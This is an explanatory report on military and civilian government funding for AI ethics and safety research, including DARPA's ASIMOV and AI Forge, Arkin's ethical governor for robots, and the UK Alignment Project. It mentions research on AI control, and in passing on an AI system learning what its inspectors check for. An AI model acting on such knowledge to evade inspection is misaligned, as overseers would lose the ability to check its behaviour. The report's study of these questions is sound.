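Hibbard's one example of military funding for ethical AI was a project by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, for the US Army Research Office. Arkin received $300,000 over three years, or about $100,000 a year, a tenth of what MIRI was raising from donors each year in the early 2010s. Later military projects have been much larger. Their sponsors mostly justify them on practical grounds, saying that armed forces want to use AI and need to know when they can rely on it.

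### An artificial conscience for the Army

Arkin found the project "a hard sell", according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody laughed at him. He proposed the project in 2006 and received much less money for it than from any of his earlier Pentagon grants. He suspected that this reflected the military's limited enthusiasm.

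Arkin still thought the Army had good reasons to pay. Soldiers who break the laws of war can face war crimes charges, damage their unit's morale and turn local people against them. Armies train soldiers to follow those laws, and he argued that their robots must follow them too.

The project began with an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, states that 56% of respondents thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. People with military experience and policymakers accepted robots in war more readily than the public did. These figures don't represent public opinion, because the typical respondent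 was a man in his 20s or 30s who liked technology, and only 11% of respondents were women.

Arkin and his students then built software to keep a robot within the laws of war. Its main part, the "ethical governor", sits between the software that plans an attack and the controls that carry it out. Before a weapon fires, the governor checks whether a human has obligated the robot to attack the target and whether any rule forbids the attack. For example, a commander's order to strike a vehicle parked beside a hospital creates an obligation, but the governor blocks the shot if the robot's rules forbid strikes near hospitals.

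A second program, the "responsibility advisor", would tell the operator why the robot had refused. The operator could overrule the refusal only if two people signed off, and military lawyers would receive a message so they could review the decision afterwards. The operator could also stop any attack the robot was ready to make. Arkin's team added a simple model of guilt that changed how the robot behaved, and demonstrated the model in a military scenario.

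The team tested all of this only in simulation. A simulation can show that the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it has, but a real drone would first have to recognise the hospital. If it mistook the hospital for a warehouse, the governor would allow the attack.

Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use the system, and said that researchers usually get "little or no feedback" after handing in their work. The Army remained interested in the subject, and its two recent grants to the University of Massachusetts Lowell for research on AI in warfare are worth $4.2 million, 14 times as much as Arkin's.

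### The Navy's grant for moral robots

The US Navy made a much bigger grant in May 2014, a few months before Hibbard put his book online. Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reported that the Office of Naval Research would provide $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to study how to give robots a sense of right and wrong.

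This project received $1.5 million a year, about 50% more than MIRI was raising in the early 2010s. Hibbard called MIRI the most important source of funding for the "general problem" of ethical AI, and whether the Navy grant contradicts him depends on what he meant by that phrase. MIRI worried about AI that might become far more capable than people, which the Navy project did not address. But the project wasn't limited to weapons. Its publications, which Tufts University lists, include work on robots that care for older people and on the ethics of robots that touch people.

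Paul Bello, who directed the Navy's cognitive science programme, told Tucker that engineers were already "playing catch-up" on the ethics of self-driving cars. He did not want the military to be equally unprepared where lives were at stake. Even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to evacuate first in a disaster. Bello expected the research to be most useful in rescue and medicine, but would not rule out robots on the battlefield.

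The researchers planned a robot with several layers of moral reasoning. A fast layer would flag situations that might raise an ethical problem. Slower layers would reason by logic and analogy, and the robot would then justify its decision in English. Some of the team studied how a robot could reject an instruction and explain why. Such a robot is closer to Arkin's governor than to a machine that always obeys.

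The project also produced findings about how people judge robots. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people to judge humans and robots in a dilemma where sacrificing one person would save several. The participants expected robots more strongly than humans to make the sacrifice, and blamed robots more for failing to make it. They thought a human was allowed to sacrifice the one person, but blamed a human more for doing so than for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the same difference in three further studies. Users might therefore condemn the actions of a robot programmed to follow human norms exactly. The experiments measured what people expect, though, and can't settle what a robot ought to do.

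Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and critic of armed drones, doubted that Navy-funded research could produce a moral robot. He told Tucker that a robot can't understand suffering and would only follow "a human designer's idea of ethics". He did not object to the example that the researchers gave the press, a robot that schedules help for wounded soldiers, but he feared that the military would extend such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill.

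Arkin claimed only that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, who follow their rules of engagement less consistently. If he is right, a robot could save civilian lives without caring about anyone. But Sharkey's worry about weapons would remain, because software that makes a robot more trustworthy also makes it easier to justify arming one. In Arkin's survey, 69% of respondents thought that robots would make it easier to start wars.

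The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which paid for the Navy project, still exists. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reported that its latest grants average $7.5 million over five years, the same as the Navy team received. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, chose the 20 winners from 451 initial proposals. The scheme covers all of science, and its best-known results concern fuel cells, X-ray imaging and materials, so research on robot ethics is a small part of what it supports.

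### Measuring the ethics of a weapon

DARPA has mostly treated trust in AI as an engineering problem. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid university and company teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their output to users. For instance, an intelligence analyst who receives an alert about a suspicious vehicle needs to know what triggered the alert before deciding whether to act.

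DARPA began another programme, ASIMOV, with a call for proposals in January 2024. The programme aims to measure how well autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. By December 2024 DARPA had hired seven contractors, including the arms companies Lockheed Martin and RTX. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*, CoVar, another contractor, has a contract worth $8 million. That is more than the Navy spent on its whole project.

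According to DARPA (2024), ASIMOV would produce benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether a machine is ready to handle it. DARPA stressed that the programme would not build weapons or write the software that controls them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA intends to publish the work and open the finished tools to everyone. It has also appointed a group to advise the contractors on legal, ethical and social questions.

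Kitware, another of the contractors, has published a test that shows how such a measurement might work. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the Pentagon's five principles for AI, that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. The system then generates thousands of versions of a mission and records how often the drone succeeds.

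Each observation has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In Diller and colleagues' example of recognising vehicles, rain, fog, altitude and how far the time is from noon each get a score, and the overall difficulty is the lowest of the four. If a drone searches in the heaviest rain and fog, eight hours from noon, each of those conditions scores 100, but if it flies at only 1,700 metres, its altitude scores 30 and the whole trial counts as 30.

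This measures how hard it is to see a vehicle, which is only part of what most people would mean by ethical difficulty. The test can also vary the number of bystanders, and accurate recognition matters morally, since a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a mobile radar may kill the people inside. But a drone could recognise every vehicle through thick fog and still attack one it should have left alone, so a high score for spotting targets would be little evidence of good judgement.

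The scoring can also mislead because failing a task can raise the score. In one worked example, a drone passes three tasks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. In a second run it fails the easiest task. Only successes count towards the score, so the score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 66%, but a commander who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

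ASIMOV also provides some of the clearest evidence of military funding for AI ethics outside the United States, although the money is American. Its contractors include the University of New South Wales in Australia and the American arm of the Swedish arms company Saab. An Israeli university posted the original call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), on its research office's website. These examples don't show how much other countries' armed forces spend on such research.

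### AI Forge and the safety researchers

DARPA's newest programme, AI Forge, is much closer to what safety researchers at AI companies and charities do. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science, and with a government centre for AI standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three research areas:

- interpretability, or making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people
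- control, or finding strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and preparing to keep human control over more capable ones
- adversarial robustness, or making AI that still works properly when an enemy deliberately attacks it

DARPA told universities in its request for information that teams will compete for awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. These awards are large for the field. The latest grants from the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies set up, averaged about $450,000. But DARPA expects to make only "several" awards at a time. Ten a year would cost between $7.5 million and $30 million if none exceeded $3 million, and even $30 million is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

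The stated purpose is military. DARPA wants "breakthroughs in AI for national security" and says that private companies neglect many of the most important problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. In its report on those problems, DARPA (2026) called the area "underfunded and under-explored". That description fits control much better than interpretability, because interpretability was the largest safety topic at the three leading machine-learning conferences and control hardly featured. Companies such as Anthropic also spend heavily on safety research, but DARPA may be right that they have little reason to study how an intelligence officer should read a model's explanation during an operation.

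Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the programme's 15 research problems. The organisers will revise these problems every six months. Universities would get access to large models and enough compute to study them, which few can afford. DARPA advertises the programme to companies as a chance to gain "national security credibility" and help shape how the government checks future AI systems. This could create a conflict of interest, because the companies that supply the models also influence which weaknesses in those models researchers examine.

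Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions responded to the request for information. The responses only described what each institution could do, so they show interest in the money rather than a commitment to military work. The non-profit Riverside Research will run the competition, and a governing council will choose the winners after teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The programme's website, run by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

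The organisers also looked for applicants among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, invited universities to take part. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* notes that participants will share the intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences. These terms should suit researchers who want others to use their results. Only American universities, including military academies, can apply.

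### What the Pentagon asks universities to study

Programmes with "ethics" or "control" in their descriptions are a small part of military AI research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) took a broader view in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* by examining grant solicitations, which are published calls describing the research a funder wants. They downloaded 46,175 of these from a US government website and kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. Discarding files that were not PDFs left 7,187 documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

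No one could read all of these closely, so the researchers used three computational methods to decide what to read:

- They put the documents in a searchable database, which let them find keywords and filter the results by date or agency.
- They grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, to find programmes that the Pentagon repeats.
- They built a topic model, a statistical tool that finds words which tend to occur together, and used it to sort passages into 40 themes.

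Widder and colleagues then read selected documents themselves. Many academics think that basic research, which has no specific use in view, is morally safer than applied research, which has one, because it is further from the battlefield. Their main argument is that the Pentagon's funding calls blur the line between the two and steer academics towards military ends.

A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no particular product in mind, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". It also lists training students for defence jobs among its aims. A call from the Army Research Office for basic research on laser sensing mentions that the work could help aim artillery. Another call offers basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied funding later. Academics who want these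 grants have to think about military uses when they write their proposals, but they can still tell themselves that the work is basic. Widder and colleagues think this gives them "moral wiggle room".

The researchers also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises an AI method, points out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. A 2021 call credits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but then questions whether it would work on practical problems. The past success makes the method look worth funding, and the remaining problem directs the next round of research towards military needs.

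Military funders quickly became enthusiastic about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Calls for proposals from 2017 and 2018 criticised its "crippling fragility", and several banned it. By 2021, a call predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cybersecurity tasks within ten years, though it acknowledged that deep learning offered few guarantees about its behaviour. The funders were partly following academic fashion, since new techniques tended to appear in calls soon after they became popular with researchers. Widder and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which academics and the Pentagon each influence what the other wants.

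DARPA's calls state their purpose more openly. Widder and colleagues searched them for "AI" and found 101 results, dated 2010 to 2023. One programme was meant to develop a camera that could recognise suspicious activity without human help. Another was meant to estimate soldiers' emotions from head-mounted cameras. In a 2019 call, DARPA requested technologies that would give the United States "increased lethality".

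The paper also gives some figures for the scale of military research:

- In 2022 the Department of Defense accounted for 41.2% of the federal budget for research and development.
- Less than 10% of the department's share went on basic and applied research together, and most of the rest on developing weapons and other systems.
- Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so it made up less than 2.5% of the department's total.
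- Carnegie Mellon University, a leader in AI, got 42% of its research funding from the department.
- For 2024 the department asked for $1.8 billion for the research, development and testing of AI.

A university that receives 42% of its research money from one sponsor would find that sponsor very hard to replace. Carnegie Mellon normally insists on the freedom to publish research that the military pays for. It also separates weapons research from other defence research, but Widder and colleagues point out that it has classed Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as non-weapons research on the grounds that the university fitted no weapon to it.

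The study has important limits. Widder and colleagues examined what the Pentagon asked for, and they acknowledge that they did not investigate which grants it made. The research it funds may differ from what its calls describe. For example, the Navy's project on moral robots came from one of the three recurring programmes that they studied most closely, yet some of its papers were about care for older people. The researchers also describe their examples as "indicative" rather than a survey of all the documents, so the study doesn't show what share of calls steer academics towards military uses. They also did not compare the calls with those of civilian agencies, which may also favour proposals that promise to serve the agency's goals.

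Widder and colleagues openly oppose American militarism, and in the acknowledgements they credit Carnegie Mellon's enthusiasm for the military with inspiring the paper. Their quotations are still good evidence that a call for basic research can have a military purpose, because the Pentagon wrote the quoted text.

### Whether reliable weapons are ethical weapons

Armed forces have a strong motive to fund research on AI safety and reliability because they can't use a system that attacks the wrong target or fails when an enemy interferes with its sensors. *Trust or Bust*, a paper on autonomous weapons, argues that finding and fixing software defects can make a weapon more ethical and improve a mission's chances of success. Civilians could also benefit, since a method for checking whether a model stays within its limits should be as useful in a hospital as in a drone.

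But a reliable weapon does what its user wants, even if the user wants something terrible. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls adherence to the commander's intent a "key facet" of the programme, and an army planning to attack a village would want the same from its drones. The page defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel in their work, without requiring those principles to be good.

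Some of the projects answer this objection much better than others. Arkin's governor could block an order that broke its rules, and an officer who overruled it would leave a record for military lawyers. Some of the Navy's researchers worked on robots that reject instructions. Kitware's test covers whether a system can be shut down if it behaves in unintended ways, but the drone it tested only had to search for targets and report them. How well AI Forge answers the objection will depend on the projects it chooses. Interpretability could help an investigator find out why a drone killed civilians, but it could also help an engineer improve the drone's aim.

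Military sponsors also expect safety research to speed up the use of AI. A 2022 DARPA call that Widder and colleagues quote describes trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". AI Forge has a similar hypothesis, that research on interpretability, control and robustness will lead industry and government to adopt AI faster. This is a reasonable goal if the systems become safe enough, but the total harm could grow if armed forces use many more of them while each becomes only slightly safer. Suppose research halves a drone's rate of fatal errors, and this persuades an army to fly four times as many missions. Twice as many people would die from its mistakes, unless the drones replaced something more dangerous.

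This work still belongs in a count of ethical AI research, since a drone that can distinguish an ambulance from a radar truck avoids some harm to people. But counting all military research on reliability would also bring in a lot of ordinary weapons engineering. A useful test, as with instruction training at AI companies, is whether the sponsor would have paid for the work if it cared only about performance. The Army would have wanted robust sensors in any case, but it had little need of Arkin's guilt model to win battles.

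### Taking the money or refusing it

Researchers who study the ethics of AI disagree about whether to accept military money, sometimes within the same team. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2017) discusses how to teach the subject. One co-author, Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, refuses military funding and has published an essay explaining why. The paper's acknowledgements list NSF grants for his research. Another co-author, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, is a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons. His sponsors include a research office of the US Air Force and Australian and European research councils.

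Walsh's example suggests that taking military money doesn't always keep a researcher from criticising military uses of AI. Sireesh Gururaja, one of the three researchers behind *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, also thanks the military for partly funding his work, though not that paper. Open publication offers some protection too, because anyone can use or challenge the results, but the sponsor can also use them and probably has the most resources to do so.

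*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. In addition, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons.

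Both uses are military, so the sponsor's identity can't explain the difference. Most respondents seem to have cared more about how the military would use the research than about who funded it. Widder and colleagues' argument about basic research therefore matters more, because academics who judge a project by its use need to know what that use will be.

The respondents did not trust the military much either. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to act in the public interest on AI at 0.73 on average, compared with 1.56 among the American public. The survey is seven years old, and only 17% of those contacted took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The survey also had no question about whether researchers would accept military money to make AI safer. Since 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority,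 some of those who opposed work on weapons might well have accepted such a grant.

Charities and a defence programme both helped pay for this survey. The researchers published its finding that the military sponsor had a poor standing among AI experts, but one case can't show that military money never influences what researchers write. The finding may also have been useful to the sponsor, since an organisation that wants help from AI researchers needs to know which projects they will refuse.

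## What do civilian governments fund?

Hibbard wanted public awareness of AI's dangers to lead to public funding. Outside defence, such funding mostly began in 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes. These institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, and some also do research or pay outsiders to do it. An institute's budget covers all of this work, so it is usually larger than what its government spends on research grants.

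### Britain's AI Security Institute

DSIT, Britain's science department, budgeted £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a 9% cut even before inflation. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the same four-year total of £240 million, which is about 0.4% of DSIT's research and development budget for the period.

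The Treasury changed this plan in October 2026 by announcing another £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute receives the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

The extra money belongs to a package that looks more generous to safety research than it is. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The security measures on the Treasury's list come to £415 million, but £295 million of that mostly pays for using AI against other dangers:

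- £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £65 million for monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures
- £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents
- £70 million for a centre that will search important computer systems for weaknesses

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biological laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is more than the government's £165 million for the whole biosecurity initiative, though credits and cash can't simply be added. Separately, the Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which counts as ethics research in the broad sense.

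The institute spends much of its own budget on testing. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the main developers. The institute also publishes Inspect, a free platform for evaluating AI systems. Testing overlaps with research, because reliable tests have to be invented before anyone can run them, but universities can't apply for the money the institute spends on its own testers.

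The institute covers only part of what Hibbard meant by ethical AI. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the science secretary, Kyle (2025), explained that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

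Public money for those subjects comes mainly from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. One of its schemes places researchers in government departments to work on AI regulation, intellectual property and public trust. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI would move to a new business and science department.

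### British grants to outside researchers

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme supported 20 projects on how AI failures could disrupt hospitals, banks or transport. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* puts the maximum grant at £200,000, so the grants totalled no more than £4 million. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for problems such as AI misuse and ways around a model's safeguards. According to the institute's *Grants* page, the fund's awards range from £50,000 to £200,000, and applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money.

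The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky long-term projects, announced £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. The programme aims to build a checker that tests an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of its surroundings. For example, an AI that managed an electricity grid could switch off a power station only after the checker had proved that the risk of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit. If the model of the grid were inaccurate, the real risk could still be higher.

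Safeguarded AI is a small part of ARIA's work. According to Pinsent Masons, the government promised the agency at least £1 billion in its 2025 spending review for breakthroughs in every field. ARIA also contributes to the joint call with Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences for research on groups of AI agents. Manifund reports that grants from the call will be up to $1 million over one or two years.

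### How the Alignment Project works

The Alignment Project is the largest of the AI Security Institute's grant schemes, and the one most open about its procedures. The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers, including itself:

- Five are government bodies. Besides the institute, they are UKRI, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes.
- One is CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that receives government money.
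- Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- Six are charities or investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

Manifund reports that the fund doesn't publish a breakdown by backer, so it is unclear how much the British government contributed. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up a little under half of the £12 million added in February 2026.

Applicants first sent a short proposal. Staff checked whether it was eligible, then judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The timetable on the UK AI Security Institute's application page allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. With more than 800 applications, that would have left little time to assess each one.

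This quick first stage removed about seven in eight applicants. In the second stage, expert reviewers and a moderation board studied full proposals, and about three in five of the remaining applicants won grants. An unusual idea that needed careful explanation was therefore most likely to be rejected in the first stage, before any backer had scored it.

Some of the outside advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and the AI Security Institute lists Sydney Levine as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. Advising on direction is different from choosing who gets grants, and the field is so small that a board without any of these ties might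 know much less about the subject.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). Part of a grant may come as computing credits. The institute pays in arrears and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit may struggle. Private backers may also invest in projects with commercial potential.

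Many of the first awards went to theoretical work. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying the mathematics of rules and incentives to AI. They are interested in what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers. For example, designers could make an AI system forget each inspection so that, unlike a human employee, it doesn't learn from repeated inspections what inspectors look for.

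Other grants went to Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's project to build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a second project on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

The fund may not last. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute now says on the fund's page that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who hired staff for a one-year project can't count on this fund to keep paying them.

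### Is the Alignment Project public funding?

People who call for public funding, as Hibbard did, generally want research that serves the public even when no company would profit from it. Whether the Alignment Project counts as this kind of funding depends on who pays, who decides and what the money is for.

Public money covers only part of it. Excluding OpenAI's share leaves £21.4 million, and the public contribution must be less than that because the sum also includes money from the other companies and the charities.

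Control of the fund is closer to what Hibbard wanted. A government institute runs the selection, and OpenAI stated that its contribution would not influence which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. As a backer, OpenAI has the right to score applications. It can keep its word by not using that right, but removing the right for companies whose products the research concerns would be simpler. A joint program in the United States provides a precedent. From 2019, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon offered $20 million for research on fairness in AI, and Amazon paid up to half but had no role in choosing the winners.

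The institute probably depends on these companies more for access to their models than for money. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of the institute's budget for 2025/26, and the institute could manage without it. But it would find it much harder to test OpenAI's most advanced models if the company withdrew access. The institute would still depend on that access even if its grant fund took no company money.

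Ministers and OpenAI gave different reasons for the fund. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a way to overcome it. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, argued that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Her reason is closer to the usual case for public research, while the minister's resembles the Pentagon's hope that safety work will speed up the use of AI. Useful research could come from either, but the people running a fund meant to encourage adoption could be reluctant to support a project likely to conclude that a product should be withdrawn.

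The Alignment Project is publicly run, so it is not an arm of the AI industry, but only part of its £27 million is government spending.

### Safety and fairness in the United States

The American institute, part of the government's standards agency, had a much smaller budget from the start. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for financial year 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new job was to be industry's main contact in government for testing, to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. The change resembles Britain's but goes further, because the commerce secretary presented it as a break with regulation.

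NSF has funded safety research more directly. In 2023 it began a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy on the safety of systems that learn from data, such as those that control vehicles. The first awards came to $10.9 million. As with the Alignment Project, part of this apparently public money came from a private donor.

In April 2025, NSF began cancelling grants that it judged out of line with the new administration's aims, including many on diversity and misinformation. Researchers who study whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently now have good reason to worry about how they describe their work. Technical safety research did better. In July, the White House called for more research on interpretability, control and robustness, which led to AI Forge, NSF's joint national security programme with DARPA.

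### Canada, the European Union and Asia

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, which funds academic research partly through CIFAR. The European Union spends more visibly on regulation. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, issued a tender worth about €9 million for help assessing the dangers of general-purpose models. The money pays experts to assist a regulator, though researchers could use some of the tests the contractors develop.

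Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre the national AI safety institute in 2024. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general, including privacy.

In 2024, Japan also set up an institute inside a public technology agency, and South Korea set one up inside a government research institute. China's institute, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research bodies. When an institute uses its host's staff and offices, its cost is hard to separate from the host's budget, so a missing figure for these three countries doesn't mean they spend nothing.

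| Programme | What it pays for | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | Testing, research and grants | £66 million | Budgeted |
| The same, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Testing, research and grants | £240 million | Budgeted |
| The same, October 2026 addition | Testing, research and standards | £120 million | Promised |
| Alignment Project | Research grants | £27 million | Awarded, paid in arrears |
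| Challenge Fund | Research grants | £5 million | Promised |
| Systemic safety grants | Research grants | Up to £4 million | Awarded |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Research grants | £59 million | Promised |
| US safety institute, 2024 | Testing and standards | Up to $10 million | Budgeted |
| NSF safety programme | Research grants | $20 million | Promised, $10.9 million in first awards |
| NSF and Amazon fairness programme | Research grants | $20 million | Promised |
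| Canadian safety institute, five years | Testing, research and grants | C$50 million | Budgeted |
| EU AI Office tender | Regulation | About €9 million | Promised |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Research and testing | S$50 million | Promised |

All of these are commitments, not money already paid out. The rows may also overlap, since the institute's share of the Alignment Project may come out of its own budget.

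### Safety's share of public AI research

Governments have much smaller AI budgets than companies, so it is fairer to compare their safety spending with their own spending on AI research. Britain has the best figures for this. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UKRI will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI from 2026 to 2030. The AI Security Institute's original £240 million for the same four years is 15% of that. Adding the £120 million would raise the share to 22%, if all of it arrives by 2030.

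These percentages make the government's support look larger than it is, because the institute's money covers testing as well as research, while the £1.6 billion excludes AI projects within UKRI's other budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £2 billion for Britain's AI action plan, including new computing capacity and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI. The institute's £240 million is 12% of that £2 billion. If we count only grants, and the Alignment Project spends its £27 million over two years, that funding equals about 3% of UKRI's direct spending on AI over the same period, even with the private money included.

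The share looks much lower elsewhere. NSF says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI, so its first safety awards were about 1.6% of one year's spending. Canada's C$50 million was 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of which was for computing capacity. The EU's €9 million tender is less than 1% of the roughly €1 billion a year that the European Commission aims to invest in AI. Singapore's S$50 million would be up to 5% of the S$1 billion it has planned for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, but the two sums cover different years and the smaller one isn't only for AI.

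Each of these shares is higher than 0.41%, the ratio of charitable safety giving to American companies' spending on AI research in 2025. Britain's share is high partly because the country made safety a national speciality and partly because its public budget for AI is modest. The AI Security Institute's £66 million was worth about $88 million, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving gave that year.

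### Russell's comparison

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, contrasted over $100 billion of company spending on AI with about $10 million of public funding for AI safety research, a ratio of about 10,000 to one.

Russell's numbers fit 2024 best. Crunchbase counted $114 billion of investment in AI companies that year, and the American institute's budget and NSF's first safety awards were each about $10 million. His figure was roughly right if he meant the United States, but too low for the whole world, because Britain had already promised £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute.

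The $10 million figure is now clearly out of date if it is meant to cover all public spending on AI safety, since Britain's institute alone had almost nine times as much in 2025/26. It looks less dated as a measure of grants to outside researchers. Without OpenAI's share, the Alignment Project is worth at most $29 million, or about $14 million a year if spent over two years, though ARIA's programme and the smaller British schemes would add to that.

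Company spending has grown too. The $376 billion that four technology companies spent on buildings and equipment in 2025 was about 4,300 times the British institute's budget. In 2026, investment in AI companies and capital spending together may reach $1.29 trillion, or 16,000 times the institute's planned $80 million. American companies' AI research alone, estimated at $203 billion for 2026, would be about 2,500 times that budget. Including other governments' spending would lower all three ratios, but those governments would have to spend a total of about $49 million to bring the 16,000-to-one ratio back down to Russell's 10,000 to one.

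## Who funds ethics research at universities, and does the money shape the work?

Many professors who study the ethics of AI have at some point taken money from the companies that build it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known attempt to count them. It examined 267 computer science professors at Toronto, Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out how many had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI.

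The brothers read the professors' web pages and CVs and recorded "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each person. Professors counted as ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. A second, wider measure added company money for graduate or postdoctoral work and any past job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting.

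| Professors | Direct company money (yes / no / unknown) | Share of known cases | Any tie (yes / no / unknown) | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 125 / 23 / 119 | 84% |
| Working on AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 75 / 10 / 50 | 88% |
| With an ethics paper | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 32 / 1 / 16 | 97% |

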